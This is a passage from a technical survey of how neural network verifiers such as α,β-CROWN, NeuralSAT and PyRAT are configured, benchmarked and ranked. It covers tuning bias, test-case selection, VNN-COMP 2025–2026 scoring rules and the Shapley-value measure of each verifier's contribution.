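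α-CROWN searches for such slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, DeepPoly is the special case with no steps, and each step costs a full backward pass through the network. Every slope along the way gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any point, but stopping early may leave the bound loose.

The step size also matters. For the first margin, L is 0.8 − α when α is above 0.5 and 2α − 0.7 when it is below. Starting from a slope of 1, a step size of 0.1 proves the margin positive after three steps and reaches the best slope after five. With a step size of 0.01, the slope is still 0.9 after ten steps and L is −0.1. With a step size of 1, the slope alternates between 0 and 1, so the proof never succeeds.

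### Other settings that matter

Slopes also affect the intermediate bounds, and ideally each hidden neuron's bound would have its own set. Wang and colleagues point out that the number of slopes would then grow with the square of the layer width. They share slopes among the neurons of a layer, so the number grows only in proportion to the width. Alberti's settings file for running α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu, in *Support alpha-beta-CROWN configuration files*, also shares slopes, with a comment that this makes the bounds slightly looser. The file sets the optimiser to ten steps.

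Verifiers that use multi-neuron constraints let users choose how many to add. With everything else fixed, adding a constraint can never loosen the bound from an exact solver, but it makes the linear program larger. A verifier with more constraints can therefore prove fewer properties within a time limit.

Batch size is the number of subproblems the graphics card handles at once. It does not change the bound on each subproblem, but it affects how many the verifier finishes before the time limit. Alberti's file sets it to 1,000, while *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes processing tens of thousands at once. Larger networks need more memory per subproblem, and the developer of Agate, a VNN-COMP 2026 entrant, used smaller batches for them.

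The branching rule can have a large effect on speed. Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN with two rules. BaBSR makes a quick estimate of how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the highest. FSB takes the best few of BaBSR's candidates, computes bounds for them and picks the one that improves most. The paper also lists published results for BDD+, another bounding method that runs on graphics cards, with both rules. The average times over 100 cases per network, with a limit of one hour, were:

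| CIFAR-10 network | BDD+ with BaBSR | BDD+ with FSB | β-CROWN with BaBSR | β-CROWN with FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 808 s | 309 s | 226 s | 118 s |
| Wide | 506 s | 166 s | 118 s | 78 s |
| Deep | 266 s | 10.5 s | 6.1 s | 5.7 s |

On the deep network, β-CROWN with FSB is 47 times as fast as BDD+ with BaBSR but less than twice as fast as BDD+ with FSB. Changing only the branching rule in BDD+ with BaBSR makes verification about 25 times as fast, and changing only the bounding method makes it more than 40 times as fast. The factor of 47 therefore can't be split into separate contributions from branching and bounding, and the measured speed difference between the bounding methods depends on which branching rule they share. However, the BDD+ results come from two different papers, and the later version of BDD+ may include other improvements.

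### Intermediate bounds

Two methods that differ only in their last step can look far apart if one of them also starts from tighter ranges for the hidden neurons. Suppose x lies between −3 and 3 and a network computes

z = 2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

m = 1.5 + ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

Here z equals 2 − |x|, so its true range is again −1 to 2. The margin equals 1.5 + z, so m* is 0.5. Linear bound propagation finds the exact range of z, but IBP gives −4 to 2 because it treats the first two ReLUs as independent.

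In the last step, the verifier replaces ReLU(z) with αz and ReLU(−z) with its upper line. That line is (2 − z)/3 if the verifier has the exact range and 2(2 − z)/3 if it has the interval range. In both cases the result is lowest at z = −1, which gives L = 0.5 − α from the exact range and L = −0.5 − α from the interval range:

| Choice of slope in the last step | L from the interval range | L from the exact range |
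|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| CROWN's default rule | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Optimised | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a paper compares two verifiers. The first always uses a slope of 1 and starts from intervals, while the second optimises its slopes and starts from exact ranges. Their bounds differ by 2, but the last step accounts for only half of that difference.

Comparing the methods twice separates the two effects. Running both from the same intermediate bounds shows which method's last step is tighter. Letting each compute its own intermediate bounds within the same time limit shows which complete method gives the tighter result. The choice of shared bounds can affect the first comparison. In the example, optimised slopes tie with CROWN's default rule when both start from the interval range, but lead by 1 when both start from the exact range, so the first comparison is worth doing with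 both loose and tight ranges.

The two comparisons can have different winners. Wang and colleagues prove that with fixed intermediate bounds, β-CROWN at its best reaches exactly the LP bound, so it can tie with an LP verifier but not beat it. When β-CROWN also optimises the intermediate bounds, it can beat an LP verifier that keeps its original ones. (Salman and colleagues' LP-LAST and LP-ALL show the effect of intermediate bounds alone, because they have the same last step.)

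Intermediate bounds also make the β-CROWN results described earlier harder to interpret. On the small fully connected digit classifiers, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget tightening some intermediate bounds with mixed-integer programming before branch and bound began. In the comparison on 1,000 images, β-CROWN's two largest leads over PRIMA, both about 19 percentage points, came on these networks. The results compare complete verifiers fairly, but they don't show how much of the lead comes from β-CROWN's own bounding method.

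### Default or tuned settings

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, describes two ways to compare verifiers and considers both valid. One is to run each verifier with its default settings. The study of 79 networks did this to show what practitioners will get, since they usually keep the defaults and may lack the expertise to adjust dozens of settings. Using the defaults also prevents researchers from tuning a verifier to the test cases.

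A developer is more interested in what a method can do than in how it performs with its default settings. The defaults may suit a different kind of network or graphics card, and a poor result may only mean that someone chose them badly. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) notes that many of the most successful tools combine several strategies and that their performance can vary significantly with the settings.

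VNN-COMP compares tools that their developers have tuned. Developers may use different settings for each benchmark, but in 2025 they had to choose those settings before the final test sets became public, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. This stops developers from tuning on the individual test images, but not on the networks, which they see in advance. The rule does little to prevent tuning on the test properties of a benchmark such as ACAS Xu, where they are a fixed public list.

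Some entrants tune very little. NeuralSAT's developers write that it runs on all kinds of VNN-COMP benchmarks without parameter tuning. It came second in 2025 and fourth of 13 in 2026. Both competition reports list the same version of its code, so it may have run on the new 2026 benchmarks unchanged. This is good evidence that a verifier can do well with its default settings, although developers can choose those defaults with earlier competitions in mind.

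Ladner and colleagues suggest reducing tool tuning in future competitions. The report on the first three years had already suggested restricting it, to encourage tools that tune themselves. The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues explain that a more sophisticated tool may have poor settings if SuperSimple beats it.

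### Unequal tuning and tuning on the test cases

A comparison of tuned verifiers is misleading if one gets more tuning than the other. Authors know their own method best and have the most reason to improve its score. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) measured this problem for methods that train networks to be easier to verify. When they tuned every method with the same evaluation budget, most beat their published results, and recent progress looked much smaller than earlier papers had suggested. Verifiers may differ in how much they gain from tuning, but published comparisons of verifiers are open to the same bias.

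Tuning a verifier's settings on the test cases is a separate problem because it inflates the results. Suppose a verifier has 20 possible settings that are equally good on average. On 100 test cases, every setting proves the same 40, fails on the same 30, and has an independent 50% chance of proving each of the other 30. The settings prove 55 cases on average, but the best of the 20 will typically prove about 60. Reporting only the best result therefore overstates how many proofs to expect on similar new cases by about five.

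The remedy is to give each verifier the same tuning budget, tune it on one set of cases, and report results on another. Reporting the default results alongside the tuned ones also helps, because a large difference means users will need to tune the verifier themselves.

A verifier can fairly tune its settings on a test case if it does so during the run and the tuning time is counted. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* does this for S-shaped activations. CROWN normally uses binary search to find the points where its bounding lines touch the curve. The paper instead uses SMAC, an automatic tuning program, to choose the points that give the highest final lower bound for each case, which improved the average bound by 25%. Overfitting is not a concern because every choice of points gives a valid bound.

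### What automated configuration has achieved

To test how much tuning can improve complete verifiers, König tuned 62 parameters of Gurobi, the mixed-integer solver used by the verifiers MIPVerify and Venus, without changing the verifiers' encodings. No single setting significantly improved the average processor time. One setting was 500 times as fast as the default on one case but timed out on another that the default could solve.

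König therefore built portfolios of up to four settings that run in parallel until one finishes. The tuning used 92 digit images, with another 92 for validation, and took 192 hours for each portfolio. Every method got 38,400 seconds of processor time per image for MIPVerify, so a portfolio of four settings had 9,600 seconds for each. The results below are for the 500-neuron network that Tjeng and colleagues found hard to verify. The average time counts each timeout as ten times the limit and leaves out images that no method solved:

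| Gurobi settings | Cores | Timeouts | Average processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 32 | 21.29% | 39,772 s |
| Default | 4 | 17.74% | 22,065 s |
| Default | 1 | 17.66% | 20,117 s |
| Portfolio | 4 | 14.96% | 8,478 s |

König reports a speedup of 4.7 for the portfolio over the default on 32 cores. Running the default on a single core halves its average time, which reduces the portfolio's speedup to 2.4. The portfolio had 270 fewer timeouts than the single-core default. Each timeout counts as 384,000 seconds, so when averaged over roughly 8,600 images, these timeouts account for the whole difference in average time. Tuning helped MIPVerify finish more cases, but it didn't make the typical case faster.

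The counts behind these percentages add up to 10,000 images, so they seem to include the 184 used for tuning and validation. Those 184 images are too few to explain 270 extra solved images.

For Venus, the reported speedups were factors of 10.3 on the same network, 7.3 on another digit classifier and 3.0 on ACAS Xu. The largest was measured against Venus with default settings, while the other two were measured against Venus with settings its developers had published. The portfolios also switched off Venus's own method of adding constraints and let Gurobi add them, so the gains don't come purely from tuning Gurobi. On ACAS Xu, one extra solved case accounts for nearly all of the speedup.

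Tuning for 192 hours works out to about 70 seconds per image for 10,000 images, but nearly four hours per image for 50. Tuning can also fail if the cases are too hard. MIPVerify timed out on more than 80% of the ACAS Xu cases, which left the tuning program with almost no basis for distinguishing good settings from bad ones.

Tuning a narrower group of settings may barely help. *Adaptive Cut Selection in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2022) used SMAC to tune how the solver SCIP chooses extra constraints. On neural network verification problems, the median improvement over the default was 0.5% on the training cases and −0.4% on the test cases.

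Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2025), in *Cubing for Tuning*, tuned the settings of the verifier Marabou separately for each problem. Their program, TACO, divides a problem into 4,096 subproblems, uses 30 of them to choose among 12 strategies, and checks the choice on 15 others before solving the rest. They compared TACO with the same divide-and-solve procedure without tuning, on eight cores with a limit of one hour.

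On 259 problems about a robot navigation system, TACO found a new strategy for 53 and cut the total time on those by 44%. All 53 strategies split the inputs less often than the default, and 45 never split them. This contradicts the usual advice to favor input splitting for networks with few inputs, and means that even problems from the same benchmark can need different settings.

In a test on a logic formula, Wu and colleagues tuned on a single subproblem, and two of ten random seeds produced a strategy that worked badly on the rest. The check on separate subproblems rejected it both times. Without the check, the program used the strategy and became much slower.

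On the other set, 235 problems about patterns of neuron activity, TACO solved 216 and the untuned version solved 163. But TACO found no new strategy for any of these problems. While collecting subproblems for tuning, it briefly attempted many of them, which happened to be a good way to find counterexamples. Running the same collection step with default settings would separate this effect from the effect of tuning.

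## Choosing test cases and turning results into a ranking

Changing the test cases, or scoring the same answers by a different rule, can reverse the ranking of two verifiers even when they have equal budgets and good settings.

### Cases that separate nobody

A test case distinguishes two verifiers only if one solves it and the other doesn't. The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 cases, grouped into 24 benchmarks of related cases. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck finished first and second overall and tied for the best score on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Those 13 contain 62% of the cases. On LinearizeNN, which concerns a controller for taxiing aircraft, nine tools solved all 60 cases. Cases that no tool can solve within the time limit are equally uninformative.

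The competition includes SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 cases in a benchmark of malware classifiers, so that benchmark is of little use for ranking advanced tools. A benchmark that is hard for SuperSimple can also fail to separate the best tools. SuperSimple solved only 15 of the 60 LinearizeNN cases, yet the benchmark did not separate the best nine tools.

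The mix of sat and unsat cases matters too. An attack alone can solve a sat case, so sat results are weak evidence of how tight a verifier's bounds are. A comparison of tightness should therefore use the unsat counts, which can rank verifiers differently. N2v had the fourth-highest number of sat answers in the regular track but only the tenth-highest number of unsat answers, while NeuralSAT was seventh for sat and third for unsat.

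### Filtered cases and networks trained for one method

Benchmark designers often remove easy cases, which can determine a method's score. The α,β-CROWN team left every image that plain CROWN could verify out of its CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, so CROWN necessarily scores zero on the remaining unsat cases. SuperSimple proved none of the properties in either benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139. The filter probably explains much of this gap, although SuperSimple also tries α-CROWN and may have run out of time on its machine without a GPU.

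Filtering is reasonable for comparing advanced verifiers, because it saves time on cases they would all solve. But it makes the benchmark unsuitable for measuring how much those verifiers improve on CROWN.

Training can favour a method in the opposite way, as it did for IBP on the photograph classifier with good interval bounds described earlier. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained partly with CROWN, which should make them easier for verifiers that use similar bounds. A comparison is safer if it includes networks trained with several methods. The CORA benchmark includes networks trained normally, networks trained for good interval bounds, and networks trained with the CORA team's set-based method. CORA came only eighth on this benchmark, so a team that designs a benchmark won't necessarily do well on it.

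The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, one of them with collaborators. A benchmark's best tool gets a score of 100, and the average scores of the top four tools were:

| Tool | Seven benchmarks from the α,β-CROWN team | Other 17 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 92.3 | 96.0 |
| PyRAT | 54.4 | 84.3 |
| NeuralSAT | 50.4 | 80.7 |

α,β-CROWN had the top score, alone or tied, on every benchmark that other people proposed, so its own benchmarks don't explain its win. They do widen its lead over PyRAT, from about 16 points per benchmark to about 38. This could be because the seven suit α,β-CROWN's approach or simply because they are harder, and Vibecheck's good results on them fit either explanation.

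### Cases selected by one verifier's runtime

Konstantin Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark, new in 2026, selects cases by how long α,β-CROWN took to solve them. Kaulen trained six photograph classifiers to be both accurate and easy to certify, then ran α,β-CROWN with its standard settings on 10,000 test images for each. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 reached the limit of 1,000 seconds. From each network, Kaulen drew ten cases:

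| α,β-CROWN's runtime | Cases per network | Cases in total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 s | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 s | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |
| Timeout | 3 | 18 |

Timeouts make up 5% of the original runs and 30% of the benchmark. This selection spreads the difficulty well and avoids using most of the budget on trivial cases. But it is based on which cases are difficult for α,β-CROWN, and these may differ for other verifiers.

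This invented example shows how much selecting test cases by one verifier's runtimes can distort a comparison. Suppose verifiers A and B are tied, each solving 900 of 1,000 cases. Both solve 850, A alone solves 50, B alone solves 50, and neither solves the last 50. If we draw 50 cases at random from those A solved and 50 from those on which A timed out, A solves 50 of these 100 by construction. B solves about 72, 47 from the first group and 25 from the second. Selecting by B's runtimes instead would put A ahead by the same amount. Keeping only the cases A solved would give A a score of 100% and B about 94%.

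The selection in Challenging Certified Training should therefore put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, but it still came first, solving 38 of the 60 cases. Vibecheck solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. α,β-CROWN's lead is more convincing than the same lead would be on randomly chosen cases, although its developers could adjust its settings before the competition.

The 60 cases don't directly show what share of ordinary test images each verifier can handle. One network had 1,433 timeouts and another had 132, yet each contributed three cases, so one case represents about 478 timeouts on the first network and 44 on the second. Weighting each case by the number of runs it represents would correct for this, but the estimate would be imprecise because each case would stand in for so many others.

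### Making old cases harder

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by making stable neurons unstable. For example, suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so its ReLU returns z unchanged. The identity

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

replaces it with two ReLUs whose inputs both range from −1 to 1. The output is the same, but a linear relaxation now loses accuracy where it used to be exact.

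Any known answer to the original case also holds for the rewritten one. However, ReluSplitter increases only one kind of difficulty, and a verifier that recognised the pattern could undo the rewriting. In 2026 the benchmark had 120 cases, including originals and rewritten versions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, and the next two tools solved 108, so the benchmark still separated weaker tools but not the top two.

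### VeriStress-GT: robust cases by construction

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build cases with known answers and several different kinds of difficulty. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, has nine types of network. In each type, a mathematical argument or an exact calculation shows that the network is robust, and the designer can make the case harder without changing the answer:

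| Type | Why the network is robust | Main way to make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Exact radius | MILP finds the critical radius, and ε is set below it | Move ε closer to the critical radius |
| Constant on box | The first layers map the whole box to one point | Enlarge the layers that follow |
| Exclusive activations (MEAP) | At least one neuron in every pair is always active | Add pairs of unstable neurons |
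| Input corners | The margin is concave, so its minimum is at a corner that can be checked | Add neurons that bend near the original input |
| Contractive convolutions | Each block shrinks any change to the input | Add blocks or reduce the spare margin |
| Paired biases | Two neurons share an input, and the one with the larger bias never has the smaller output | Add pairs or enlarge the image |
| Softmax attention | Changes are too small to alter which score is highest or to use up the margin | Lengthen the sequence |
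| Linear attention | One item dominates each weighted average | Weaken its dominance |
| Polynomial network | A separate calculation shows that the decision boundary misses the box | Move the boundary closer |

MEAP stands for "mutually exclusive activation patterns". Each pair of neurons has inputs

z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀),

where x₀ is the original input, w is a vector of weights and γ is a small positive number. The two inputs always add up to 2γ, so the larger one is at least γ. Suppose γ is 0.1 and w·(x − x₀) ranges from −1 to 1. Each neuron's input then ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, and each is unstable. A verifier that bounds them separately has to allow for both being inactive, which never happens. The network's margin is the smallest of the pairs' larger outputs, so m* is at least 0.1 however many pairs there are.

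### The difficulty profile

To explain why a verifier times out, Troxell and colleagues compute five numbers for each case:

- The **minimum margin** M is the lowest margin found at a sample of points in the box. A small value means that the network may be close to a misclassification.
- The **relative interval gap** G compares the interval bound with that margin.
- The **unstable fraction** U is the share of neurons that IBP can't prove stable. For activations other than ReLU, it counts neurons whose slope varies by more than a threshold.
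- The **local-region complexity** A is the logarithm of the number of different gradients of the margin at the sampled points, after scaling and rounding.
- The **effective gradient dimension** d measures how many input values the margin is sensitive to. If g is the gradient at a sampled point, d is the average of (Σ|gᵢ|)² / Σgᵢ². It is 1 if only one input matters and 100 if 100 inputs matter equally.

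The formula for the relative interval gap is

G = (M − L_IBP) / (|M| + η),

where L_IBP is the interval lower bound and η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula for d has the same safeguard.

For the network with margin 1 − |x|, and assuming that the sample includes the true minimum, the gap is:

| Radius ε | M | L_IBP | M − L_IBP | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
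| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 9 |

Between the first row and the last, the interval bound becomes a little over twice as loose, but G grows by a factor of more than 13 because M shrinks as well. G is therefore a reasonable indicator of difficulty but not a pure measure of looseness. (The other numbers for this network are U = 1, A = log 2 and d = 1.)

With many inputs, sampling tends to overestimate M, which makes G too low if L_IBP is negative. Troxell and colleagues include extra points near the edge of the box, which should reduce this error but won't remove it.

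### Five verifiers on 225 cases

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 of these cases with a limit of 600 seconds each. They added two older benchmarks, MNIST_fc and oval21, with a limit of 360 seconds. The cases each verifier solved correctly were:

| Type of case | Total | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEAP | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | – |
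| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Input corners | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | – |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Constant on box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Contractive convolutions | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | 18 | – | – | – |
| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | – | – |
| Polynomial network | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | – | – |
| **All VeriStress-GT cases** | **225** | **193** | **188** | **160** | **122** | **105** |
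| MNIST_fc | 90 | 41 | 35 | 47 | 38 | 37 |
| oval21 | 30 | 15 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 3 |

A dash means that the verifier doesn't support that kind of network.

The ranking of PyRAT and NeuralSAT reverses between types of case. PyRAT solved all 14 MEAP cases in an average of 21 seconds, while NeuralSAT solved six and averaged 510 seconds. On the exact-radius cases, NeuralSAT solved 27 and PyRAT 19. Rankings change just as much between the older benchmarks. PyRAT came first and Marabou third on MNIST_fc, but Marabou came first and PyRAT fourth on oval21. A suite with more MEAP cases and fewer exact-radius ones would put PyRAT ahead of NeuralSAT on the types both support.

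The totals also combine a verifier's strength with the range of networks it supports. α,β-CROWN solved 193 in total and nnenum solved 105, but on the three network types that nnenum supports, both solved 105.

All the tests ran on a server with 32 processor cores and no GPU. This puts α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT at a disadvantage, because both normally use a GPU, and the results don't show how they would compare with the other verifiers if they had one. On the contractive cases, which make up more than a fifth of the suite, the verifiers differed only in speed. Troxell and colleagues also ran few repeats with different random seeds.

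The difficulty profiles suggest reasons for some of the timeouts. The last 16 cases in MNIST_fc have relative interval gaps of at least 200,000, far above the rest, which points to loose relaxations. In oval21, at most two verifiers solved each of cases 10 to 16, which have effective gradient dimensions above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in MNIST_fc. The measures can also interact, as the unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective gradient dimension was small. These correlations come from a limited set of cases, so they are better for choosing what to test next than for proving why a verifier failed.

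The input-corner cases provide more direct evidence. Their local-region complexity is zero and their effective gradient dimension is close to zero, yet verifiers slowed down or timed out as the relative interval gap grew. Researchers could test a new relaxation on these cases and a new branching rule on MEAP.

### Wrong answers near the critical radius

All 225 cases are robust, but several verifiers reported counterexamples for some of them. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. Some errors occurred at a radius of 0.999 times the exact critical radius. If the critical radius is 0.01, the box ends only 0.00001 short of a real counterexample.

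The known answer here also depends on a solver, since MILP is used to calculate the critical radius. With a typical solver tolerance of a millionth, a gap of 0.00001 is probably safe, but for a network with a critical radius of 0.001, the gap would be no larger than the tolerance. For the types with algebraic proofs, the known answer doesn't depend on a solver.

A suite of only robust cases can't expose false proofs, because a program that always answered unsat would get a perfect score. Troxell and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with radii above the critical radius. They found that a popular verifier mishandled properties with several alternative output conditions and returned false unsat answers. The developers have since fixed the bug.

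VeriStress-GT is best suited to identifying a verifier's strengths and weaknesses. Its networks have unusual structures chosen to make a proof possible, and nobody knows how often trained networks pose the same difficulties. Its totals are therefore weak evidence of how well a verifier performs on ordinary classifiers.

### How VNN-COMP calculates scores

VNN-COMP gives 10 points for each correct sat or unsat answer, nothing for a timeout, an error message or "unknown", and −150 points for an incorrect answer. It then divides a tool's total on each benchmark by the best total that any tool achieved:

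benchmark score = 100 × (tool's points) / (best tool's points).

A negative total counts as zero. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so each benchmark has the same maximum weight regardless of its size.

A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if at least one but fewer than half do. The two tracks have separate rankings.

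This equal weighting prevents one huge benchmark from deciding the competition, but it can reverse the ranking by cases solved. Suppose one benchmark has 200 cases and another has 40:

| Tool | Solved, first benchmark | Solved, second benchmark | Total solved | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 5 | 185 | 100 + 50 = 150 | 100 + 12.5 = 112.5 |
| B | 150 | 10 | 160 | 83.3 + 100 = 183.3 | 83.3 + 25 = 108.3 |
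| C | 0 | 40 | 40 | – | 0 + 100 = 100 |

A solves 25 more cases than B overall, but B wins by 33 points because its five extra cases on the small benchmark count for more than A's 30 extra cases on the large one. The order of two tools can also depend on a third. If C enters and solves all 40 cases in the small benchmark, A moves ahead of B, even though A and B haven't changed.

The weights differ a lot. Cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for controllers, has 12 cases and safeNLP has 1,080, so one correct answer on Cersyve adds as much to the final score as 90 on safeNLP.

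### The 2026 ranking

The results for the regular track were:

| Place | Tool | Score | Cases solved | Of which unsat | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 1 |
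| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 0 |
| 8 | N2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 955 |

Vibecheck finished second, 65 points behind α,β-CROWN. Of those points, 39 come from one benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. Neither tool proved any properties there, so more than half of the gap has nothing to do with how tight their bounds are.

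Bright solved 57 more cases than NNV but finished two places lower because it supports fewer kinds of network. NNV scored on 19 benchmarks and Bright on 11. On each of those 11, Bright scored at least as high as NNV, with a total of 1,001 compared with NNV's 811. Someone with a plain ReLU classifier would have good reason to prefer Bright, while someone with many kinds of network might prefer NNV.

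The vote also affects the ranking. If the six extended benchmarks had counted towards the main score, N2v would have gained 178 points and overtaken Bright, which scored nothing in the extended track.

### The price of an incorrect answer

With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 150, an uncertain answer is worth submitting only if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. This discourages most guessing, but a well-informed guess can still gain points on average. SobolBox estimates a network's output range from samples and an optimiser, and its developer describes its unsat answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It earned credit for 204 of them, none of which was a proof, including full marks on two benchmarks, and received only two penalties. The scoring therefore gives credit for correct verdicts even when the tool has no valid bound to support them.

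The effect of a penalty depends on the benchmark. nnenum gave one incorrect answer on ACAS Xu and one on Cersyve, which lowered its scores from 98 to 90 and from 25 to zero, respectively.

Penalties also decided third place. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct and 86 incorrect answers, which comes to

963 × 10 − 86 × 150 = −3,270 points,

and so a score of zero. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT. The totals don't show whether the 86 answers were false proofs or counterexamples that failed the official check. Agate's 955 errors were largely due to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, according to its developer, so its score of zero says little about its bounds.

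*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* provides a direct test of how much the error rule matters, because it scores the same runs in two ways. The official ranking accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property exactly when the organisers run it. The alternative allows a tolerance of a millionth. With the tolerance, more counterexamples are valid, and more unsat answers therefore become incorrect:

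| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Score, small tolerance | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place. Nineteen of NNV's unsat answers change from correct to incorrect, and each change lowers its score by 160 points before normalisation. nnenum solved about 500 more cases than NNV under both rules, so it would have ranked ahead by cases solved.

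SobolBox gained 382 errors and lost 64 points, while NNV gained 19 errors and lost 99 points. The likely reason is that a negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, so further errors there don't lower the tool's score. A tool with many errors on a few benchmarks can therefore lose fewer points than one with a few errors spread over several. The organisers publish the error counts beside the score, which lets readers see this.

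### Measuring what a verifier adds

A ranking by score or cases solved doesn't show whether two verifiers solve the same cases. König and colleagues addressed this using 79 networks, 41 for digits and 38 for photographs. They verified 100 images per network, initially at a radius of 0.012, with each verifier's default settings and a limit of 3,600 seconds per case. CPU-based verifiers had one core and 3 GB of memory each.

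Let s(V) be the number of cases that at least one verifier in a set V solves. The marginal contribution of a verifier v is the number of cases that the set would lose without it:

MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v).

This gives no credit to two verifiers that solve exactly the same cases, since removing either one loses nothing. The Shapley value avoids this by adding the verifiers one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what v adds:

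φ(v) = (1/n!) × Σ [s(v and the verifiers before it) − s(the verifiers before it)],

where n is the number of verifiers and the sum covers all n! orders.

The Shapley value has a simpler formula for this kind of score. If k verifiers solve a case, each of them comes before the other k − 1 in 1/k of the orders, so a verifier's Shapley value is the sum of 1/k over the cases it solves. For example, if A and B solve the same 80 cases and C solves 10 others, their marginal contributions are 0, 0 and 10, and their Shapley values are 40, 40 and 10.

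König and colleagues report each measure as a share of the total over all verifiers. For the processor-based verifiers on 2,500 digit cases with ReLU networks, the results were:

| Verifier | Cases solved | Share of marginal contributions | Share of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Neurify | 871 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
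| BaBSB | 358 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

VeriNet solved the most cases but had the smallest marginal contribution, while Neurify had the largest. Among the GPU verifiers, β-CROWN solved the most digit cases (2,247 of 2,500), but its share of marginal contributions was 0.00 because the other two verifiers together solved nearly all the same cases.

The shares make Neurify's contribution look larger than it was. All five verifiers together solved 1,913 cases. VeriNet and nnenum alone solved 1,817 even with half the time limit each, so the other three added at most 96. Given the shares in the table, Neurify solved fewer than 40 cases that no other verifier did. That is useful but less than 2% of the test set, so a paper should report the number of cases beside the share.

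Neurify's result also reflects file formats, because it can't read images stored with three dimensions. Such images account for most of the digit cases it missed. It was often the fastest on the cases it could read.

Both measures depend on the test cases. When König and colleagues combined nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, Marabou's share of marginal contributions rose from 0.19 to 0.44 and Neurify's fell from 0.25 to 0.12. Marabou did poorly at small radii but well at large ones. When they counted only unsat answers, Marabou's share rose further and VeriNet's dropped sharply, which means much of VeriNet's contribution came from counterexamples rather than proofs.

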